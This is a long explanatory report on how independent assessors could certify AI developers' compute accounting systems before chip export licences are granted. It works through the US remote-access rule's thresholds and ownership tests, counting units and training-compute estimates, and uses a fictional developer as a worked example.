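# Certifying AI developers' compute accounting systems before licensed access to controlled chips

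## What compute accounting is and why access to chips might depend on it

Compute accounting means recording how much computing power a set of AI chips delivers, to whom and for what purpose, and checking that the recorded uses add up to the total the chips could have supplied. "Compute" refers to the processing work that AI chips do, or to their capacity to do it. A compute accounting system consists of the registers, logs, software, rules and staff duties that produce the records.

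Such records matter to governments that license the export of advanced chips, because licence conditions increasingly depend on who uses the computing power. In November 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that requires a licence for chips bound for a foreign data centre if the centre will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of capacity, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To apply such a condition, an authority has to rely on somebody's records of who used how much computing power. Certification could make those records safer to rely on. An independent assessor would examine the applicant's accounting system before the authority grants the licence, and formally state whether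 the system meets set criteria.

### Chips, clusters and the companies that run them

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that perform very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The H100, from the US company Nvidia, is a common reference point. Operators mount several chips in a server and connect many servers over a fast network to form a cluster, so thousands of chips can work on one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data centres behind the most advanced models as housing tens of thousands of accelerators.

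During training, a model learns from a large body of data, which for a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and it uses more compute as the developer runs more copies or runs them faster. Developers also use compute to try out designs and to refine models after the main training. All of this work can run on the same chips, so it is hard to tell what a chip is used for just by confirming that it is in a building.

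A developer builds AI models, a data-centre operator runs the building and the machines in it, and a cloud provider rents computing capacity to customers, who use the chips over a network without taking possession of them. US lawyers now call this "remote access". *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the rule does not define the term. One company can fill all three roles. Heim and colleagues count firms that supply computing power mainly to themselves as providers, and argue that a developer should not escape oversight by labelling its use as internal. Licensing is harder when different companies fill these roles, because the authority knows who received the hardware, but the party doing the computing may be in another country and appear only in the cloud provider's customer files.

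Fennmark, a fictional developer with invented business figures, illustrates the problem. It runs 10,000 H100-class chips in its own data centre outside the United States, where it trains and serves its own models and rents spare capacity to customers. It has applied for a licence to buy more chips.

### Units of measurement

FLOP (floating-point operations) is the usual measure of the arithmetic used to train or run a model. It is a total, whereas FLOP per second is a rate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the difference matters because a limit on the size of a training run applies to the total, while a cap on the capacity a customer may have at any moment applies to the rate.

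A chip-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour, and is the industry's standard billing unit. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's peak capacity, which combines its rate of operations with the bit length of the numbers it handles. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

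Over a 30-day month, Fennmark's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, together they could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP that month, or about 1.0 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. Their aggregate TPP is about 160 million, regardless of how much they are used. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Fennmark could therefore exceed the threshold by giving restricted customers use of about one chip in thirteen.

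### Two senses of compute accounting

Writers on AI governance use the term in two ways, and a licence condition can go wrong if its drafters mix them up.

One form of compute accounting measures how much computation went into a particular thing, most narrowly a single model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor that would tally the computation behind each intermediate result and pass the tally along as a verifiable "receipt". An inspector could then trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up, if the system tracked the origins of each result closely enough to avoid counting the same work twice.

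Heim and colleagues estimate compute at a coarser level, as the total one customer used on one cluster. A provider can calculate this from billing data by multiplying together the hardware's peak rate, the time the customer had it and an assumed utilisation. It can also measure the machines directly, using data such as the chips' built-in counters or power draw. The total is useful even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was running, because no single job can have used more than that.

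In the other sense, which Baker and colleagues note departs from earlier usage, compute accounting means verifying how much AI compute a party used and then verifying that its declared uses account for a high fraction of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this simply as adding up the declared and verified uses, comparing the sum with what the chips could have done, and checking whether the remaining capacity is enough for a large hidden job that would violate the agreement.

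Suppose Fennmark reports that training a model last month took 4.2 million chip-hours. Even if that figure is exactly right, 3.0 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is equivalent to more than 4,000 chips running day and night, over five times the 750-chip threshold. The remaining hours may have gone to inference, idle time or a customer whom the licence excludes, and the training figure doesn't show which.

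For a licence that depends on who uses the chips, the balance is the more important of the two, but it is accurate only if the counts that go into it are accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some operations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration would omit a third of the work without anyone having lied, and an assessor who had not settled the counting rule in advance could mistake the difference for concealment.

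### What the system has to be able to do

A certificate for a compute accounting system would have to cover three abilities, which can fail separately.

The system must identify chips and users. Fennmark's register should tie each chip to a serial number and a location, and its customer file should tie each account to a real organisation. If an account called "Heron Research" belongs to a small local firm, and that firm belongs to a group with its headquarters in a restricted country, the record has to identify the group, because the US rule depends on who the ultimate parent is.

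It must also separate permitted from restricted uses, physically or in the records, so that staff can total each one. If Heron and Fennmark's own researchers share a cluster of 1,000 chips and submit jobs through one account, Fennmark may know the cluster's total to the last chip-hour and still be unable to work out how much of it went to Heron.

The system must also track amounts over time. Heron rents 400 chips in January, adds 200 in March, and takes another 200 in May through a reseller. No single order comes near the 750-chip threshold, but together they total 800. Fennmark will notice only if its system adds the reseller's order to the other two.

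### Certifying a system and verifying a declaration

Certifying a system means assessing whether its controls would work if staff followed them, and whether they did work over a trial period. Verification here means checking one particular claim. For example, an assessor might certify Fennmark's system in June. If Fennmark then declared in October that no restricted customer had the use of more than 500 chips during the summer, somebody would have to check that statement against job logs, invoices and other evidence. Financial auditing similarly separates reporting on a company's controls from reporting on one year's accounts.

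A company can have a sound accounting system and still make a false declaration, if a manager overrides the system and signs one. A company with chaotic records can also make a true declaration that nobody is able to confirm. Certification is worth having mainly because it makes this second situation less likely. It gives the authority some assurance, before any chips move, that it will be able to check later declarations.

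Baker and colleagues propose a verification framework in which a verifier would establish that declared uses are accurate, that those uses comply with the rules, that known clusters have no large undeclared uses, and that no undeclared clusters exist. Compute accounting helps with the third check by balancing use against capacity at known clusters. Even if the accounts for Fennmark's data centre balanced perfectly, the authority would need other ways to look for a second site that Fennmark had left off its register.

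### Why check before the chips arrive

The main argument for checking first is that an authority can withhold a licence far more easily than it can recover installed chips. If it refuses a licence, the applicant loses time and business, but the chips stay where they are. Avellar and Grunewald observe that diverted compute is hard to track or reclaim once the chips are abroad. The US government can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller by itself, but a criminal case requires indictment and extradition, and inspecting records or premises abroad may be impractical without another government's cooperation.

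Inspection after delivery has its own weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A records check before licensing would not necessarily have prevented the scheme, but the allegations suggest that an authority should hesitate to rely entirely on inspection after delivery.

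The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, supports the general approach but does not represent a UN position. It describes compute as detectable, because large-scale development needs a great deal of physical equipment; excludable, because a supplier can withhold hardware, unlike an algorithm that has been copied; and quantifiable. It also outlines an arrangement in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model, compute providers verify the notice before granting large-scale access, and only certified developers from participating jurisdictions obtain that access. Certifying developers' accounting systems is a narrower idea than certifying the developers themselves, and it would fit inside such an arrangement.

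The argument is weaker for rented capacity, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer without recovering any hardware. It still applies, because cutting off access does not undo training the customer has already done. An authority also keeps some power after it approves an export. Under the November 2026 rule, as the National Law Review explains, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes. But the authority has to learn of the change first, and it is likely to depend on the same records to do so.

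A company can keep excellent records and later misuse its chips, which is the plainest objection to certification. An assessor can establish what an accounting system can do and how staff have run it so far, but this is only some evidence of future conduct, not a guarantee. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the checks they propose rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, who could in principle falsify the documents. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. A project using 50 of Fennmark's 10,000 chips would take up half a per cent of the total, which could easily fall within the margin of error. Certification seems most useful against large diversions, because whoever is responsible must either leave a visible gap in the accounts or forge enough entries to fill it.

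### The missing standard

An assessor would also need a standard to assess against. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an undated commentary that compute accounting had no generally accepted standard, which made due diligence and audit harder. Large companies had built their own tools for logging compute by project, and cloud providers offered theirs, but measurement varied across the industry and sometimes between divisions of one company. CSET contrasted this with financial accounting, where companies follow generally accepted accounting principles, so outsiders can combine and compare figures from different firms. It called on standards bodies to bring together the most experienced companies and agree on common rules.

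Licensing requires somewhat less than CSET wanted. An authority can judge Fennmark's records even if it cannot compare them line by line with a competitor's, provided that Fennmark's counting rules are explicit and stable. Without a common standard, though, the authority loses consistency, because each assessor would have to decide what counts as use, how to treat recomputation and how large a gap to tolerate. Two assessors could then reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre.

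No known scheme certifies compute accounting systems specifically, though an unpublicized one may exist. Avellar and Grunewald report that the United States has no accreditation system for third-party export auditors. They classify audits of the compute that cloud providers supply to each customer as "novel", meaning that export-control authorities do not yet use them but could build them from existing methods. They also mention that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is developing an assurance framework to make the end use of compute more transparent within Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

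## Deciding what the records must prove

Without a common standard, an assessor can start from the licence condition and ask what evidence would show that a developer had broken it. Conditions are usually too vague for this, so someone first has to restate them as claims specific enough that a particular entry in the records could prove them false. For example, nobody can check a log against an order not to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies until someone defines how much is significant, which companies count as Chinese, which machines are covered and over what dates.

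The US remote-access rule of November 2026 supplies most of the specifics. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applied to Fennmark, its main test becomes something like this:

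> Since 19 November 2026, companies headquartered in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one, have never had access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at Fennmark's linked data centres, directly or through another customer.

That sentence is a working translation of the legal test, and BIS does not ask anyone to sign it. Almost every phrase in it requires a different record.

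### The 12 million threshold

The test comes from section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exporting sensitive commercial technology. It applies first to the seller, which needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted companies with access above the threshold. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. A second National Law Review (2026) article points out that the section does not cover computing power that customers rent in a US facility, because the chips there have not left the country. Fennmark's supplier therefore has to find out about Fennmark's customers, and will ask Fennmark for the records.

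Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP by one chip's TPP gives the equivalent number of chips. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers. The National Law Review article lists an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so 757 H100s fall just below the threshold, at 11,984,824 TPP, and 758 exceed it, at 12,000,656.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold, and the same article estimates the number at 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its B300. A customer's record has to give the chip model as well as the number of chips, because 500 H100s provide 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and 500 B200s provide 18 million, which is above it. A customer that adds whole racks can also cross the threshold in one step. Three Nvidia GB300 racks of 72 chips each provide about 11.7 million TPP, and a fourth brings the total to about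 15.6 million.

Earlier US measures relied on facts that were easier to observe from outside. According to the National Law Review article, BIS guidance of May 2025 drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence, which an exporter could have counted from its own shipments. The new threshold depends on who gets the computing power after delivery, and only the data centre's records are likely to show that.

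It is unclear whether the length of access affects the count. The threshold, as the law firms quote it, has no averaging period, and TPP measures capacity, not hours of use. If a restricted customer rents 800 H100s for a single afternoon, it has had access to 12.7 million TPP. The safest reading is that the threshold applies to the highest TPP a customer can access at any moment.

The other question is whether to add unrelated customers together. Suppose two restricted companies with no common owner each rent 400 H100s from Fennmark. Each has 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. The rule's plural wording, access "to or for companies", favours adding them up, as does WilmerHale's description of BIS as counting the access that companies covered by the rule receive. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states the threshold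 for a single company and advises data centres to track the total for each customer group. Fennmark should keep both totals, and the licensing authority should specify in the licence which one applies.

### Which sites and which customers

A customer's chips in different buildings count together toward the threshold if the buildings work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as separate sites whose physical or digital network connections let them operate as a single pooled resource. Katten lists the signs as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If Fennmark gives Heron Research, the customer with a restricted parent, 400 H100s at each of two sites, the total is 800 if one scheduler assigns jobs across both, or 400 at each if the sites run separately. To show that the sites are separate, Fennmark would need network diagrams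 and scheduler settings, because the chip register would be the same either way.

The restricted countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the destinations under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 of them as of the rule's date, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Lebanon, while the National Law Review article counts 22. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Such lists change, and other rules use different ones, so a customer file should record the countries themselves and the date of the check, not just "restricted: no". Staff can then screen everyone again when a list changes without rebuilding the records.

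A company's headquarters is usually easy to establish, but its ultimate parent can be harder to trace. A company in Oslo may belong to a holding company in Luxembourg that belongs to a group in Shenzhen, and the test applies to the Shenzhen group. BIS expects customer checks to go further. Note 3 to the section covers direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in restricted countries, which Holland & Knight read as requiring attention to control as well as ownership. According to the National Law Review article, BIS says this is to prevent avoidance through restructurings and spin-offs. A file that records only the majority shareholder could miss a founder in Shenzhen who owns 20% of the shares but has most of the votes.

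Indirect access is the hardest part of the test to record. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble extends the requirement to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Suppose Larkfield, an independent German firm, rents 900 H100s from Fennmark and trains a model that it supplies to a retailer in Beijing. Fennmark's logs would accurately show the 900 chips, and its file on Larkfield would correctly list the firm as German, but neither would show the retailer.

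Fennmark can learn about the retailer only from Larkfield or from evidence outside the data centre. Katten recommends that data centres obtain statements from customers about how they will use the chips, including for model training. It also recommends contracts that prohibit resale and restricted use and give the data centre rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A signed statement is weak evidence if the customer is dishonest, but it gives an assessor something to test. It is unclear how much of Larkfield's computing power should count if only one of its ten models went to Beijing. Larkfield would have to record its own jobs by model before anyone could divide the total.

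### Changes after delivery

A claim about how chips are used can be true when they arrive and become false later, even if the chips never move. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so according to WilmerHale, whoever possesses the hardware must get a new authorisation, even a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. Sellers that ship without a licence must also warn recipients about the requirement, and Katten says they must do so in writing.

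The records therefore need to date both the amount of compute and the customer's identity. Fennmark might rent 800 H100s to an independent Danish company in January, and a Chinese group might buy that company in August. The contract, the chips and the number of hours would be the same in September as in July, but the threshold test would have a different result. A system that checks ownership only when a customer signs up would miss the change.

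A data centre that was providing a "significant" volume of compute to restricted companies before publication, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date. Counting from 19 November 2026, that deadline is 17 February 2027, and applying by then would not be enough. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think the 12 million threshold is a plausible guide.

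An applicant in this position needs to establish what each customer could use just before 19 November. Allocation logs and invoices from that week would be good evidence, but a spreadsheet that staff compiled from memory in January would not, particularly for customers who came through resellers.

### The recommender exclusion

Section 744.24 excludes computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which retailers and social media platforms use to rank, filter or suggest products and content. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. A&O Shearman note that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

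A claim that chips are used "exclusively" for one purpose is hard to prove, because one counterexample refutes it. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 of Fennmark's H100s to rank products, and at night runs a language model on 20 of them to write product descriptions. The other 980 chips still only rank products, but the retailer's use is no longer exclusive. To show that the exclusion applies, Fennmark would need a complete list of the retailer's jobs and some way of telling what each one did. A sample of jobs might include the language model, but a sample without it would not prove that the retailer never ran one.

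To use the exclusion, the supplier must also submit a filing to BIS. According to Katten, the filing must include the customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the diligence performed, among other information. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* links to the filing instructions, which it says may change. The preamble also states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which seems hard to reconcile with an exclusion from the licence requirement. Katten advise clients to resolve this before relying on the exclusion.

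### When a data centre cannot answer

A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Note 3 removes most of the advantage a seller might otherwise gain by not asking. Under that note, BIS expects the seller to obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks and to be able to give it to BIS. If a data centre declines or is "unable to provide" the information, this is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the matter before going ahead.

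The presumption applies in much the same way to a data centre with poor records as to one with something to hide. If Fennmark cannot establish who owns a reseller's customers, its supplier faces the same presumption as if Fennmark had refused to discuss them. The presumption concerns the seller's state of mind and does not establish that Fennmark served anyone it shouldn't have. The seller can still resolve the red flag with better evidence.

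This gives a data centre a commercial reason to keep records that an outsider can follow. It also shows how far the legal expectations go. BIS expects information about customer checks, which a seller could provide from screening results and ownership charts without seeing a compute balance. Only figures for the amount of access would come from the accounting system itself.

### The 50 per cent test

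Since 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS interprets this to include exports where such a company is the buyer, or is the only or main remote user of a data centre. BIS takes the main user to be one that uses more than half of "total compute". Holland & Knight report that BIS believes the control has always meant this, which some lawyers dispute, and that BIS advises companies in violation to disclose it voluntarily. An applicant that has rented capacity to restricted companies may therefore want records going back to 2023.

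The size of the data centre determines which test a restricted customer meets first. If both tests are measured by capacity, the customer reaches the 50 per cent test first at sites with fewer than about 1,516 H100s, because half of that number, 758, provides about 12 million TPP, the section 744.24 threshold. At larger sites, it reaches the 12 million threshold first. For example, a customer with 60 chips at a site of 100 H100s has 60 per cent of the site but under a million TPP. At Fennmark's main data centre, a customer would pass 12 million TPP long before it held half of the 10,000 chips.

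A percentage needs a denominator, and BIS's phrase does not settle what "total compute" means or over what period to measure it. Suppose Fennmark runs a separate site with 1,000 H100s, of which Heron rents 400. During a 30-day month 200 of the site's chips await repair. Heron's jobs take 280,000 chip-hours, and all jobs at the site take 500,000. Heron's share could be:

| What counts as the total | Calculation | Heron's share |
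|---|---|---|
| Every installed chip | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
| Every working chip | 400 ÷ 800 | 50% |
| Chip-hours that jobs consumed | 280,000 ÷ 500,000 | 56% |

Only the last of the three figures is above 50%, and none is false. An applicant that wanted a low share could choose the first method, or leave dead chips on the register to enlarge the total. The authority should set the method before anyone sees the figures.

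The 50 per cent test, when measured by use, also makes Heron's result depend on other people's records. A mistake about how many hours Fennmark's own researchers ran would change Heron's share, but it would not affect the 12 million threshold, which depends on what restricted companies could use. If Fennmark's staff logged 80,000 chip-hours of internal jobs that never ran, the true total would be 420,000 and Heron's share would be 67 per cent. An assessor who checked only the restricted customers' accounts would miss the false entries.

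### Monthly reports and the January 2026 certifications

Some duties in the US rules produce records that an assessor can use, even though BIS designed them for other purposes. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a heightened risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States escape the requirement, provided that the exporter files monthly reports under a new section, 743.10. The National Law Review article on the rule gives the required fields:

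- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification down to the paragraph, the product name and the stock number (SKU)
- TPP, quantity and the date of the transaction

The report is due by the first business day of the following month. If an exporter ships 95 eight-chip H100 servers to a US company's site in Malaysia on 12 December 2026, it must report by 4 January 2027, and the entry would cover 760 chips and about 12.03 million TPP. An assessor could later compare these figures with the site's own register to catch a missing delivery. But the listed fields do not include serial numbers, so the assessor could not confirm from this comparison that the servers on site are the ones the exporter shipped. The fields also do not cover how the chips were used.

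A January 2026 rule requires more information about users. It covers exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau of chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS reviews license applications for these exports case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, only if the exporter makes the certifications set out in full in the Federal Register (2026).

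The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or certain weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them. It must also give BIS a description, obtained from the ultimate consignee (the company that will receive the chips), of the consignee's customer checks. Finally, it must list any intended remote users who rent the chips as a service and have their location, headquarters or ultimate parent in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. These countries are far fewer than those in Country Group D:5. A remote user with a Cambodian parent would count towards the November threshold but would not have to appear on the January list.

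If the consignee rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the consignee will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to an end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises it. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere. To support this claim, a consignee would need to know which models were trained on which chips and where each set of weights went afterwards, which records of chip-hours alone would not show.

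Another 50 per cent limit in the January rule, unrelated to remote users, caps the aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at half of what the supplier has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The supplier's sales records can support a claim of compliance with this limit, but the data centre's logs are irrelevant to it.

The same rule comes closest to requiring an independent check. Before export, a testing laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the deal must confirm the chips' technical specifications. It may do so by testing a sample that it picks from each batch. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time. However, the laboratory tests hardware, and the January and November rules require reports, customer diligence and statements by exporters, but not a certified compute accounting system.

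### Access to capacity and use of capacity

The main test in section 744.24 limits access, so relying on a record of use can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a company exceeds the threshold. Suppose one restricted company reserves 800 H100s and runs them for ten hours in a month, while another reserves 500 and runs them continuously for 30 days. The second uses 360,000 chip-hours, 45 times the first company's 8,000, but only the first exceeds the threshold when the two are considered separately.

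Access means the computing power a customer could have used, which job logs can understate because they show only what the customer ran. If Heron's account allows it to use 2,000 H100s but it never runs more than 300 at once, its access is 4.7 million TPP by the logs and 31.7 million by the account settings. Capping the account would be easier for Fennmark than arguing that its data centre was too busy to supply 2,000 chips. A scheduler limit of 757 H100s across all restricted companies and linked sites would let an assessor test compliance with the legal threshold by requesting a 758th chip.

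Job logs would be essential for checking a limit on use, such as a licence that allowed Heron 100,000 chip-hours a month or a law that set a FLOP limit for training a model. The account cap would show little in either case. A drafter who wants to restrict how much a company can train, but writes the condition in TPP, will not control how long the company runs its permitted chips.

The table below applies this to the US conditions. The conditions and dates come from the rules, except for the periods marked "suggested". The claims and records are suggested translations of the conditions.

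| Condition | Claim | Record needed | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.24: access threshold | Restricted companies never had access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Chip register by model; reservations, account limits and scheduler settings for each customer group | Aggregate TPP | Highest level at any moment since 19 November 2026 (suggested) |
| Section 744.24: linked data centres | The total covers every site that shares work with another | Network diagrams, scheduler settings, data-replication arrangements | Sites | Start of operation and each change (suggested) |
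| Section 744.24: indirect access | The total includes customers that train or provide models for restricted companies | Customer statements, contracts, records of model deliveries | Aggregate TPP | Length of each contract (suggested) |
| Section 744.24, Note 3: customer checks | The file identifies every customer's owners, controllers and ultimate parent | Ownership charts, company-registry extracts, dates of checks | Customers | Sign-up, regular rechecks and each known change (suggested) |
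| Section 744.24: later changes of use | No permitted use became a restricted one without authorisation | Dated history of customers, owners and allocations | Changes; aggregate TPP | Continuous after delivery |
| Section 744.24: existing services | Any significant service to restricted companies that continues has a licence | Allocation logs and invoices from before publication; the licence | Aggregate TPP | Before 19 November 2026; licence by 17 February 2027 |
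| Section 744.24: recommender exclusion | Every job under the exclusion only ranked, filtered or suggested | Complete job list by type; the filing to BIS | Jobs; aggregate TPP | As long as the supplier relies on the exclusion |
| Section 744.23(a)(3): primary remote user | No restricted company had more than 50% of total compute | Use or capacity for every customer, and for the whole data centre | Percentage, by a method fixed in advance | Each month (suggested) |
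| Section 743.10: monthly reports | The report includes every shipment that relied on the US-headquarters exclusion | Sales and shipping records with the required fields | Chips or servers; TPP | Calendar month; due on the first business day of the next |
| January 2026 rule: remote users | The list names every intended remote user with ties to the eight places | Customer file with locations, headquarters and ultimate parents | Customers | At application, with later updates (suggested) |
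| January 2026 rule: model weights | No undisclosed end user received weights without BIS's authorisation | Register of models trained on the chips; log of weight transfers | Models; transfers | From the chips' first use (suggested) |

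## Choosing units and counting rules

The main US limit is in TPP, but a data centre keeps few of its records in that unit. Fennmark's scheduler logs chip-hours, its researchers describe training runs in FLOP, and its sales staff send invoices in dollars. An assessor has to convert between these units, and each conversion depends on an assumption that an applicant could choose in its own favour.

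### When to use each unit

Chip-hours work best for showing where a site's capacity went. A chip supplies 24 chip-hours a day whatever it runs, so staff can add up jobs of every kind and compare the sum with a fixed total. The unit becomes misleading when a site mixes chip models, because an hour on Nvidia's B200 equals about 2.3 hours on an H100 when measured by total processing performance (TPP). The log should therefore keep separate hours for each model and convert them to a common unit only when someone needs a total.

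FLOP are the better unit for a limit on training a particular model, because a given run takes roughly the same number of operations on old chips as on new ones. TPP suits a limit on access to chips. Dividing a chip's TPP by the bit length of the numbers it processes gives its speed in trillions of operations per second. For an H100, which has 15,832 TPP, that is about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

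Money is the least reliable of the four. If Fennmark charges $2.50 per chip-hour, an invoice for $1 million represents 400,000 chip-hours, but at a discounted $2.00 it represents 500,000. Fennmark's own researchers may pay nothing. Invoices are still a useful check on the logs, because the finance department usually produces them separately and customers complain about errors.

### Estimating a training run from the model

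A developer that knows a model's design can estimate its training compute without looking at the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large dense transformers:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Language models are usually transformers, and in a dense transformer every parameter (a value that training adjusts) takes part in processing every token (a short piece of text). The six comes from adding the operations in the two halves of a training step. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

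Suppose Fennmark trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The token and parameter counts both need definitions. The token count has to include repeats. One model in the European Commission's annex was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion. The parameter count is harder to define for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If Fennmark's model had 200 billion parameters but used only 20 billion for each token, training would take roughly a tenth as many operations as if it used them all.

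### Estimating it from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

> FLOP = chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

An H100-class chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 40% utilisation. Fennmark's run would therefore take about 6.74 million chip-hours, or 28 days on all 10,000 of its chips. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the US access threshold, could finish the same run in about a year.

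If the number of chips changes during the run, the European Commission has developers apply the formula to each period and add the results. Utilisation is usually the least certain input, and a small error in it can matter. Entering 50% instead of 40% would raise the estimate to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two methods can also disagree because of recomputation, in which the chips repeat operations from the forward pass to save memory. Repeating all of them adds roughly one more forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Fennmark's chips would then perform about 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, a third more, to produce the same model.

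The hardware formula can give either total, depending on what "utilisation" means. If the run took 6.74 million chip-hours and the chips performed necessary operations at 40% of their peak rate, they performed all operations, including the repeated ones, at about 53%. Entering 40% gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and entering 53% gives 1.28 × 10^25. If the 40% already included the repeated work, the run would have taken 8.99 million chip-hours. An assessor who finds "utilisation: 40%" in a log has to ask whether the figure includes repeated operations.

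Number formats cause a similar problem. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so at the same utilisation an 8-bit version of Fennmark's run would take only 3.37 million chip-hours. The FLOP count would stay the same, because the European Commission counts operations equally at every precision. The log therefore needs to record the format, or an assessor might use the wrong peak rate and get a result that is wrong by a factor of two.

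*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. Across the 23 pairs of estimates it compared, the two figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study proposes using their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For Fennmark, the geometric mean of 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.28 × 10^25 is about 1.1 × 10^25.

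Reporting both figures seems clearly worthwhile because a large difference can expose an omission. Averaging them is harder to defend when the cause of the difference is known. Here the whole difference is recomputation, and the authority can decide whether to count it. Averaging would arbitrarily count about half of it.

### The EU thresholds

Such details can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Fennmark's run is 4% below the threshold if recomputation is excluded, but 28% above it if recomputation is counted.

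The guidelines exclude recomputation from the count. They are not binding, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. Under them, a developer should estimate the total before the main training run, keep monitoring it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. The Commission can change the threshold, so a licence that uses the same threshold should state the number and not just refer to the Act.

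A lower threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The guidelines' indicative test is more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, records that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission says it raised the figure after dropping examples of research models from academic groups and non-profits, because it thought those models unrepresentative.

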